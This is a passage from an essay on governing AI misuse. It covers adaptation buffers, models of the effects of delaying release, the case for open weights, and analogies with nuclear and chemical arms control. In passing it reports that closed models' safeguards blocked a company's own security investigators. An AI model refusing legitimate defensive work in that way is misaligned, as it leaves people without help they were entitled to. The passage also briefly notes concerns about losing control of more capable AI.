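Toner therefore considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many parties can train frontier models. In *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she says that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes sense for picking out the newest models for closer scrutiny, but not as the point at which models become dangerous. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a good enough model, not the best one in the world.

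To show where fixed-capability controls lead, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, and the uranium needs less and less enrichment. At first inspectors only have to watch large stocks of uranium and the few plants that enrich it. Later they have to watch smaller stocks and many more people. Eventually anyone with a few acres is under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is inspecting farmhouses. The controls become more invasive and less effective. She thinks real nuclear controls have avoided this because bomb-making never became so efficient.

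The thought experiment starts in the real world and ends close to Bostrom's "easy nukes". It is a good argument that denying people a technology becomes increasingly burdensome over time, but it doesn't show that adapting would be any better. If farmers could make nuclear bombs out of soil, it is hard to see how people would adapt, and many would want the inspectors. Toner's argument also requires that people can defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks in ways they can't against a nuclear explosion. In the interview she appeals partly to history, since people predicted disaster from the printing press and the telephone and then got used to them. This is weak evidence that people could defend themselves against engineered pandemics. Her examples of particular defences are more persuasive.

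### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Against cyberattacks, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, encourage companies to put new AI abilities into common defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpile protective equipment and test wastewater for new diseases. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and that these are rough examples. Many of these measures have little to do with AI, and the same is true of the FBI's ability to detect plots early, which she mentions in the interview.

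There are two ways to lengthen a buffer: forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier, and delaying their wide availability. Toner favours nonproliferation only as a means of delay.

Suppose that in month 0 researchers can clearly foresee a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. A developer builds it by month 6 and keeps the weights private. In month 12 another company publishes an open-weight model that can do the same.

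| Case | Defenders can start in | Open-weight model arrives in | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen, no delay | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Not foreseen, no delay | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Foreseen, open release delayed by six months | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 months |
| Not foreseen, open release delayed by six months | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

In this example a good forecast adds as much time as a six-month delay, and it restricts nobody. But the added months come before month 6, when the new model doesn't exist yet. A hospital can use them to hire staff, replace old machines and practise working without its computers, but it can't use the model to search its own software for flaws.

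The second row also assumes that the developer tells people what it has built. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) measures the useful time from when companies disclose a capability to governments. If nobody had foreseen the hospital model and its developer told no one about it until month 10, defenders would have two months.

A delay, like the proposed virology ban, also has to bind every company that could publish a match. If a second company is ready in month 13, the first company's six-month delay gains only one month. Holding back the private model of month 6 may gain nothing, unless the open-weight developer was going to learn from it, for instance by distillation.

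These periods are shorter than most public works take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, so without a forecast or a delay, that is roughly all the time available to prepare. It is therefore important to settle when a buffer begins, and usage varies. Toner's remarks on forecasting imply that it begins with a clear forecast. In 2025 she thought the buffer for one capability had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as the signal to start work on countermeasures.

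### Where preparation can interrupt the harm

A more careful account of what to do with the time comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path from an AI system to its damage into five stages:

1. Development: somebody builds a system with the capability.
2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to various users.
3. Use: somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm.
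4. Initial harm: the first harmful event occurs.
5. Impact: further damage follows from that event.

Measures aimed at the first two stages, such as safeguards and limits on access, are "capability-modifying". Adaptation covers the other three. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. They compare it to climate policy, where cutting emissions is a separate task from, for example, building sea walls.

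They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which act just before stages 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a criminal wants to use a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, get into its files and sell them to a foreign government. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could hide its employees' names and addresses, and prosecutors could make punishment likely. Defence makes the attempt less likely to work, for example by training employees to spot such emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after the files are gone. If the manufacturer had planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer wouldn't know which to trust.

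The framework helps identify measures but doesn't rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of those they list. The value of each of the three kinds of measure also depends on the threat. If hackers shut down part of the power grid, backup generators in hospitals and practice in restarting the grid could prevent much of the harm even after the attack has succeeded. After the release of a contagious pathogen, remedies may prevent less of the harm, so it matters more to stop the attempt or detect the outbreak at once.

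Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep doing this. As a discouraging precedent, they note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. By comparison, an adaptation buffer may give governments a year to act. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that developers release models in stages to allow more time. They worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to neglect controls on capabilities, which they still consider crucial. *Beyond the Binary* takes the same position on open-weight models. It describes a narrow window for preparation and says that preparation should reinforce governance of the technology, not replace it.

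### Who is delayed, and by how much

A delay helps only if it slows attackers more than defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, doubts that it always does. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can do none of these. Withholding the model could then delay the hospital longer than the attacker.

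Commey's model assumes that a group without access has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If finding one takes T years on average, the chance that the group still has none after t years is e^(−t/T). In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance of still lacking a substitute after one year is therefore 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. So publishing the AI model at the start would have added more to the defenders' expected capability than to the adversaries', assuming that both groups find it equally useful.

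The opposite is true of opportunists, who gain nearly all of the capability from publication because they have almost no other way to get it. Much of the dispute about terrorists therefore depends on which group they resemble. A small cult with little expertise probably resembles the opportunists more, so delay would work fairly well against it.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders a model first and everyone else a copy later. The early access provides a real head start only if the defenders install their protections before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With λ for the adversaries, μ for one divided by the defenders' average installation time, and τ for the length of the window, the assumptions imply that the probability of this is

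μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need six months on average to install their defenses and have a six-month window, they have a 52% chance of finishing in time, assuming adversaries find a substitute at Commey's baseline rate. Doubling the window raises the chance to 64%, while halving the installation time raises it to 74%. An unlimited window raises it to only 68%, because adversaries may still find a substitute first. These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on such choices. Still, the results support Toner's emphasis on using the time well over extending it.

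Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, make a similar point about Anthropic's practice of giving its Mythos model to selected organisations first. They support such head starts but say that a strategy for using the time is also needed. Their example is China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. In that time too few elderly people were vaccinated, and the vaccines used were less potent than the Western mRNA ones. A wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. They add that head starts have drawbacks: the public waits longer for the benefits of new models, outsiders can't easily check what a developer says about a model they can't use, and organisations without access fall behind.

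Delay may also have a political drawback. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from improving cyber infrastructure. If so, the delay and the preparation in Toner's strategy compete for resources, and a government might announce the first without ever carrying out the second.

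### When a buffer may not be enough

Toner says her strategy might fail. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, perhaps alongside economic disruption and international crises, she is pessimistic about how the world would cope. Even a single threat could arrive too soon, or infrastructure operators could find the necessary changes too hard. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the capability would already be widely available when it was discovered.

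She is also wary of the optimistic view that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Infrastructure operators are slow to fix their software, so she expects a dangerous transition period even if defenders eventually gain the advantage.

Some critics see this as a reason to restrict models now rather than wait for evidence of harm. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the EA Forum, generally prefers minimal intervention but makes an exception for dangerous open-weight models, since nobody can recall them once misuse appears. Toner's position can accommodate this argument, since she supports limited delay, but it makes her position depend more on restrictions than her title suggests. For cyberattacks, it may already be too late for restrictions. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 newsletter from Risky Business,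 argues that nobody can now confine powerful offensive capabilities to benign users, and interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission of this.

An interim restriction also needs a rule for when it ends. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) offers one by tying the acceptable level of risk to how much harm a society can absorb at the time of release. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, after hospitals and utilities have prepared. This is close to Toner's idea, but it uses readiness instead of a calendar date. But published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared, and a government that never prepares could keep citing its own weakness as a reason to prohibit release.

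Toner excludes from her argument the danger that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. She says societies have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with this. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that a buffer could help even here. If the leading closed models reliably do what their developers intend, and open-weight models are about six months behind, the closed models could warn people and help them plan during those months. But the same essay says that nobody currently knows how to make AI this reliable, and the six months would be much less useful if the closed models were dangerous too.

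Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation are really worried about this loss of control, and talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. When she presses them, they often want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against Chinese theft of American models, and time for defenders to prepare. She has little objection to any of that, and thinks they would be more credible if they said so.

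## The case for resilience and for open release

Toner thinks many advocates of open-source AI end their argument too early. They say that controls would be draconian and wouldn't work, and conclude that nobody should try them, but this doesn't address the danger of misuse. The argument could continue in two ways. One is to accept that the spread of dangerous AI is bad but argue that controls will fail and have too many drawbacks, so the effort should go into resilience, a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm. The other is to argue that open release itself makes society safer because it lets more people defend themselves.

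People often confuse the case for resilience with the case for open release because both oppose a ban on open weights, but they rest on different premises. If someone discovered a cheap and reliable way to keep dangerous models from terrorists, the case for resilience would lose its main premise, but a person who believes that open models make society safer would still not want to use that method.

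### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model has little information about what its user is doing. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a company by email. He searches social media for employees who post a lot about themselves, has a model write each of them a persuasive message, and uses the passwords they give away. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which a marketing department might also have sent. The plan that makes the request harmful is in the criminal's own software. They conclude that the main defences must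 be where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and trained staff. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

A company could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, to help it judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs, and creates new ways for personal data to leak.

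The email example suits their argument well because nearly every malicious request for an email looks like a legitimate one. A request to make a virus more contagious is suspicious whoever sends it, so refusing it blocks less legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless treat biology similarly. Because information about bioweapons is already online, they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and they expect limits on dangerous materials and equipment to work whether an attacker uses AI or the internet. This is reassuring only if a model adds little to what an attacker could already find out, and researchers have to measure how much it adds.

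### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but not that its risks do. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, drew a reply from Kapoor and Narayanan, who read him as supporting "extraordinary" government action without saying what that means. In this second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose three marks of such action:

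- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that officials expect and nobody has yet demonstrated. This counts for more when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer and on ordinary users, although the harm would come from a criminal.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

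A measure can have one of these marks without the others, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest intervention and consider voluntary testing before release low on the scale of extraordinary measures. They say such testing could even help defenders by giving them time to prepare, which is close to Toner's position. Licences for every new model or restrictions on open weights would be much more extraordinary.

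The marks help compare measures, but they don't neatly separate resilience from control. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better. That is precautionary, and it burdens companies and laboratories that have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably answer that the burden is small, and it probably is. But if the small burden is what justifies screening, someone who wants to restrict a few very dangerous models can make the same argument.

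Precaution is also easier to criticise in some fields than in others, because the harm that could occur before a government acts varies. If a government waits for a demonstrated harm before acting on email fraud, some people lose money, whereas the first demonstrated harm from an engineered virus might be a pandemic.

### One point of control

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It concentrates on keeping attackers from obtaining a capable model, though an attacker who has one must still break into a network, or find materials and equipment, and then do damage that the victims can't quickly repair. If someone leaks the model's weights, or discovers a much cheaper way to train an equivalent, several kinds of attack become easier at the same time, and a country that has neglected its other defences is left vulnerable.

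The word "single" is a little unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose separate controls on chips, weights and public services, although one equally capable open-weight model would get round most of them at once. A better objection is that brittleness comes from relying on controls alone. Suppose controls keep a dangerous model from nine in ten would-be attackers, and other defences stop nine in ten of those who get it. One in a hundred would-be attackers then succeeds. If the controls collapse, one in ten succeeds, which is no worse than if there had never been any controls.

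To answer this objection, Kapoor and Narayanan need to show that controls weaken the other defences. Their 2025 essay gives several reasons to think they do. Restrictions can deprive defenders of tools while determined adversaries train their own models. They limit the deep access that safety research needs to researchers at a few companies, and they draw attention away from other defences. They also concentrate the market, so that many products depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as the computers hit by worms in the 2000s shared the flaws of Microsoft Windows.

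The comparison with Windows doesn't clearly favour open models, though. Chinese models are now the global default among those with open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and independent tests have found them far easier to manipulate than American ones. Thousands of companies that build on the same open model also share its flaws, and attackers can download the model and study it for as long as they like.

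Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict more than chips, because a terrorist who can download a model or pay to use one doesn't need to train one. The government would also have to restrict open weights and even access to hosted models, and it would need continuing authority over what companies may release. They ask advocates of control to state in advance how far they would go, such as whether the government would have to approve every new model or stop AI researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these powers to last and grow because other dual-use technologies will follow AI.

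A few weeks later, the American government restricted hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Khawam (2026) describes these events in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

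The following weeks fit the prediction less well. The government relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In August, the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models but exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption covers American open-weight models and could end for any that make a breakthrough in capability, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"; Xinhua, 2026).

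So officials restricted the hosted models, where they had to instruct only one company, and left unrestricted the kind that a terrorist could use without anyone watching. This is backwards as protection against terrorists, but it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's remark that governments are tempted by whatever the executive can do alone.

### Encryption and flaw-finding software

Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with the history of two kinds of software. One is encryption, which the American government once tried to restrict because it would help criminals hide their messages from the police. The government imposed export controls and proposed compulsory backdoors that would let officials read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source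 code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

This history shows that a government can badly underestimate the benefits of a technology, and that it is hard to control code short enough to print on a T-shirt. The history is weaker evidence that dangerous AI can spread safely. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and even Hendrycks and colleagues' rule would let it spread. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the benefits of encryption but do not estimate how much it has helped criminals.

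They also give a smaller example that may be more useful to lawmakers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions, so it did not punish others for publishing chemistry.

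The history of flaw-finding software is a closer match to AI. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download them, including attackers. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, they became core defensive tools, paid for largely by defenders, who can use them more effectively because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan question why language models should call for extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed superhuman flaw-finding without restricting it.

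One answer is that a fuzzer usually produces a crash, and a skilled person must still work out whether an attacker could use it and then write the attack. A model that can also do this work removes a step at which many amateurs used to fail. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models bring real improvements, but their chart of the tools is a stylised sketch, so it can't show whether the latest advance is small.

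Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better patching, safer browsers and rewards for reporting flaws later improved security. They find it plausible that government action on cybersecurity could have reduced the harm in the meantime. A week of similar disruption at a hospital could cause deaths.

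### Attackers do not have to wait

Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to affect jobs slowly, because companies must build products with it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They don't infer that misuse will also grow slowly, since an attacker can do harm without going through this process. Readers could easily draw that inference from the phrase "normal technology".

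This concession weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because defenders do have to go through that process. A gang with two programmers can try a new model on the evening it is released. A hospital has to find the money, test the new tool on machines that keep patients alive, and persuade the maker of an old scanner to fix its software. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, the outlook is worse for those that need it to defend themselves. They do say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want these places to have AI-assisted security tests, and want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products.

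Biology gives defenders more opportunities to intervene. Someone with good advice from a model must still acquire materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Besides having DNA orders screened, governments could track dangerous materials and hire trusted experts to attempt the prohibited work with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences.

Resilience requires a government that can pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies, run early-warning systems and get information to thousands of utilities and hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government is bad at such work, which they blame on decades of added procedures and new ways to veto decisions. They call its record on resilience underwhelming. The recent efforts they cite include a letter in which members of Congress recommend better coordination.

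In practice, the choice may therefore be between a leaky control that a government will impose and a good programme that it will never carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a government that fails at the ordinary work will be forced into harsher and less effective controls. That may well be true, and it is a reason to want resilience, but it doesn't show that governments will build it. Toner is somewhat more hopeful, because local governments, companies and individuals can each start without waiting for international coordination.

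### The open letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking of how well models code web pages, according to The Wire China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

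Counts of the letter's signatories differ because it stayed open for signatures. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies on the first day. PPC Land gave 77 organisations a few days later, Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft claimed more than 270 on 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend, though both offer mostly closed models. The final list includes security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose views on cyberwarfare are perhaps more important than those of other signatories such as DoorDash and Spotify.

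The signatories begin with the pioneers of open-source software, who in the 1980s challenged the belief that software advances only when companies keep tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it.

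Defenders almost certainly need comparable models, but a developer could give hospitals and security companies access to a hosted model without publishing the weights. The signatories' best reply would be to cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which closed models blocked the company's own investigators, as CBS News reported. A developer could solve that particular problem by verifying investigators' identities and relaxing the safeguards for them. But nobody can vet every small company that needs to defend itself, and some defenders won't want to send confidential code to another firm's servers. Releasing the weights would let defenders use the model without permission, but it would let criminals do so too.

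The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A programmer who reads source code can notice a mistake and send in a correction, which users receive with their next update. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and a corrected version does not replace the copies that people already have. The signatories claim only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

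### Competition, liberty and concentrated power

Much of the letter is about economics. When a model's weights are public, any company with servers can offer it to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute explains. Customers can change hosts and keep whatever they have built on the model. The signatories expect this to spread AI to farms, classrooms and small businesses that can't pay the price of a frontier model for every task.

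Astral Codex Ten bases the argument from liberty on ownership. Users can own an open-weight model, but they can use a closed one only on terms that the company can change. The essay describes the alternatives as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. The Fable affair is quite good evidence for this. Customers around the world lost access to a model they were using because of one letter from Washington, and a customer with a downloaded copy of a similar model would hardly have been affected.

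Some people fear what a few companies or officials could do if everyone else depended on their models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this concentration of power a more pressing danger than an AI that escapes human control, and see wide availability as part of the remedy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also wrote that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*.

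Huang's company sells chips, and open models create demand for them beyond the few leading developers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its doubts about open ones also suit its business. These interests don't refute either side's arguments, but they make it sensible to look for reasons that would persuade someone without a financial stake.

Owning a model also brings less independence than the word "yeomen" suggests. Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most users would have to rent machines to run it, so their freedom would depend on having several companies to rent from.

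A more general difficulty is that most of these benefits don't require the dangerous abilities, but the same model file contains both the useful abilities and the dangerous ones. A farm that wants cheap help with its accounts doesn't need expertise in virology. If developers could release a model's accounting skills without its knowledge of virology, there would be much less to argue about.

### Anthropic's reply

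Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days after it appeared the company published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied ever advocating a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would shield Anthropic from competition but would not prevent attacks, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

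Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state might build more powerful models than the United States. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second worry is misuse, where he thinks open weights may present a higher risk than closed ones because safeguards are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

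Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including what it says about access and customers' control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories never wrote "necessarily", so he is disputing a slightly stronger claim than theirs, but his example is strong. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon within weeks, using widely available materials. Defence against it would take years even if all went well, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not help defenders much in that case, because they would still need time and factories to produce the defence.

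Astral Codex Ten finds Amodei's statement ambiguous. He supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which suggests that his support may soon not extend to them. Some models will fail any compulsory test that has consequences, and those models will in effect be banned from publication. Amodei can reasonably distinguish this from a ban on all open models, just as a driving test is not a ban on driving. But he doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail, which is the main thing anyone deciding whether to oppose him needs to know. He also says that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

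### Publishing first and restricting later

For now, American policy is close to what the letter's signatories wanted. In November 2026, a White House official described the administration's policy on open-weight models as "strong support", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted those models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

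Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to accept this even if one expects restrictions to become necessary. It argues that people hate preparing for disasters but overreact once a small one has happened. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack, such as one that kills two people with AI-assisted anthrax, will therefore panic the government into imposing restrictions before anyone can destroy a town. Campaigning for restrictions earlier would use up political goodwill and fail.

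This reasoning works only if AI advances gradually compared with how often terrorists attempt attacks. The essay concedes that attacks are rare and progress is fast, so a large attack may come without a smaller one first as a warning. A ban after the first deaths would also apply only to future models, since nobody can recall those already released. If the older models could only double a terrorist's effectiveness, the ban might still come in time, unless someone later found a way to get more out of them.

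Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for resilience into several groups, and expect most of them to help whatever AI turns out to be like. Open release belongs to a group that they think would help if AI remains a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing the measures in this group cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can change course on subsidies or competition policy, but with open release it can only stop future releases, because it can't recall a model that is already out.

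The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that partly accounts for this. The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, each only after it had passed independent risk evaluations. Customers would benefit from more competition and could plan ahead, and evaluators could look for dangers while the developer could still withhold the weights.

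## How far AI resembles nuclear and chemical weapons

Any rule against releasing dangerous models needs a way to stop people who ignore it. Governments can often stop people from building nuclear weapons because the material for a bomb is scarce. People who want similar controls for AI usually treat AI chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium. The strength of that comparison depends on what nuclear inspectors control and on whether someone with a dangerous model would need many chips to use it.

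### Counting plutonium and uranium

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between two groups of countries. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, may keep their weapons, but they promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members gave up the option of building a bomb and accepted inspections. In return, they received recognition of their right to nuclear power and a promise of help with it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

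The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are keeping their promise not to build bombs largely by bookkeeping, which it calls material accountancy. A country reports how much nuclear material each site holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples and count fuel assemblies to check these reports. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find only 88 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error, or somebody may have taken it.

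To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture. Some physicists think both figures are too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could quickly turn such material into a weapon.

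Accountancy has limits even for nuclear material. If a large plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, its books could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. The books also cover only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had regularly visited. The IAEA then asked its members for wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but not all of them have granted those powers.

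Nuclear controls work as well as they do because natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb. It contains about 0.7% uranium-235, while fuel for most power stations contains 3% to 5% and bomb material usually contains around 90%. Enrichment takes a plant with many centrifuges, and inspectors can use an instrument to distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. Information about weapons is easier to obtain than the material. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but the buyers still had to enrich the uranium.

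### Banning a purpose

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison with AI because most of the chemicals involved have civilian uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics and pesticides. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, and also to make mustard gas. A treaty that banned every such substance would have shut down much of the chemical industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead bans chemicals according to their purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The types and amounts must also fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to disinfect water, but the same chlorine in a soldier's bomb is a chemical weapon. The chlorine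 attacks in the Syrian civil war were illegal even though chlorine is not on any of the Convention's lists. The criterion also covers substances that the negotiators had not thought of. It applied to the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the members did not add agents of this kind to the lists until the following year.

Inspectors can't see what somebody intends, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to tell them where to look:

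- Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and VX, and their closest precursors, which have almost no other use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total.
- Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year must declare it.

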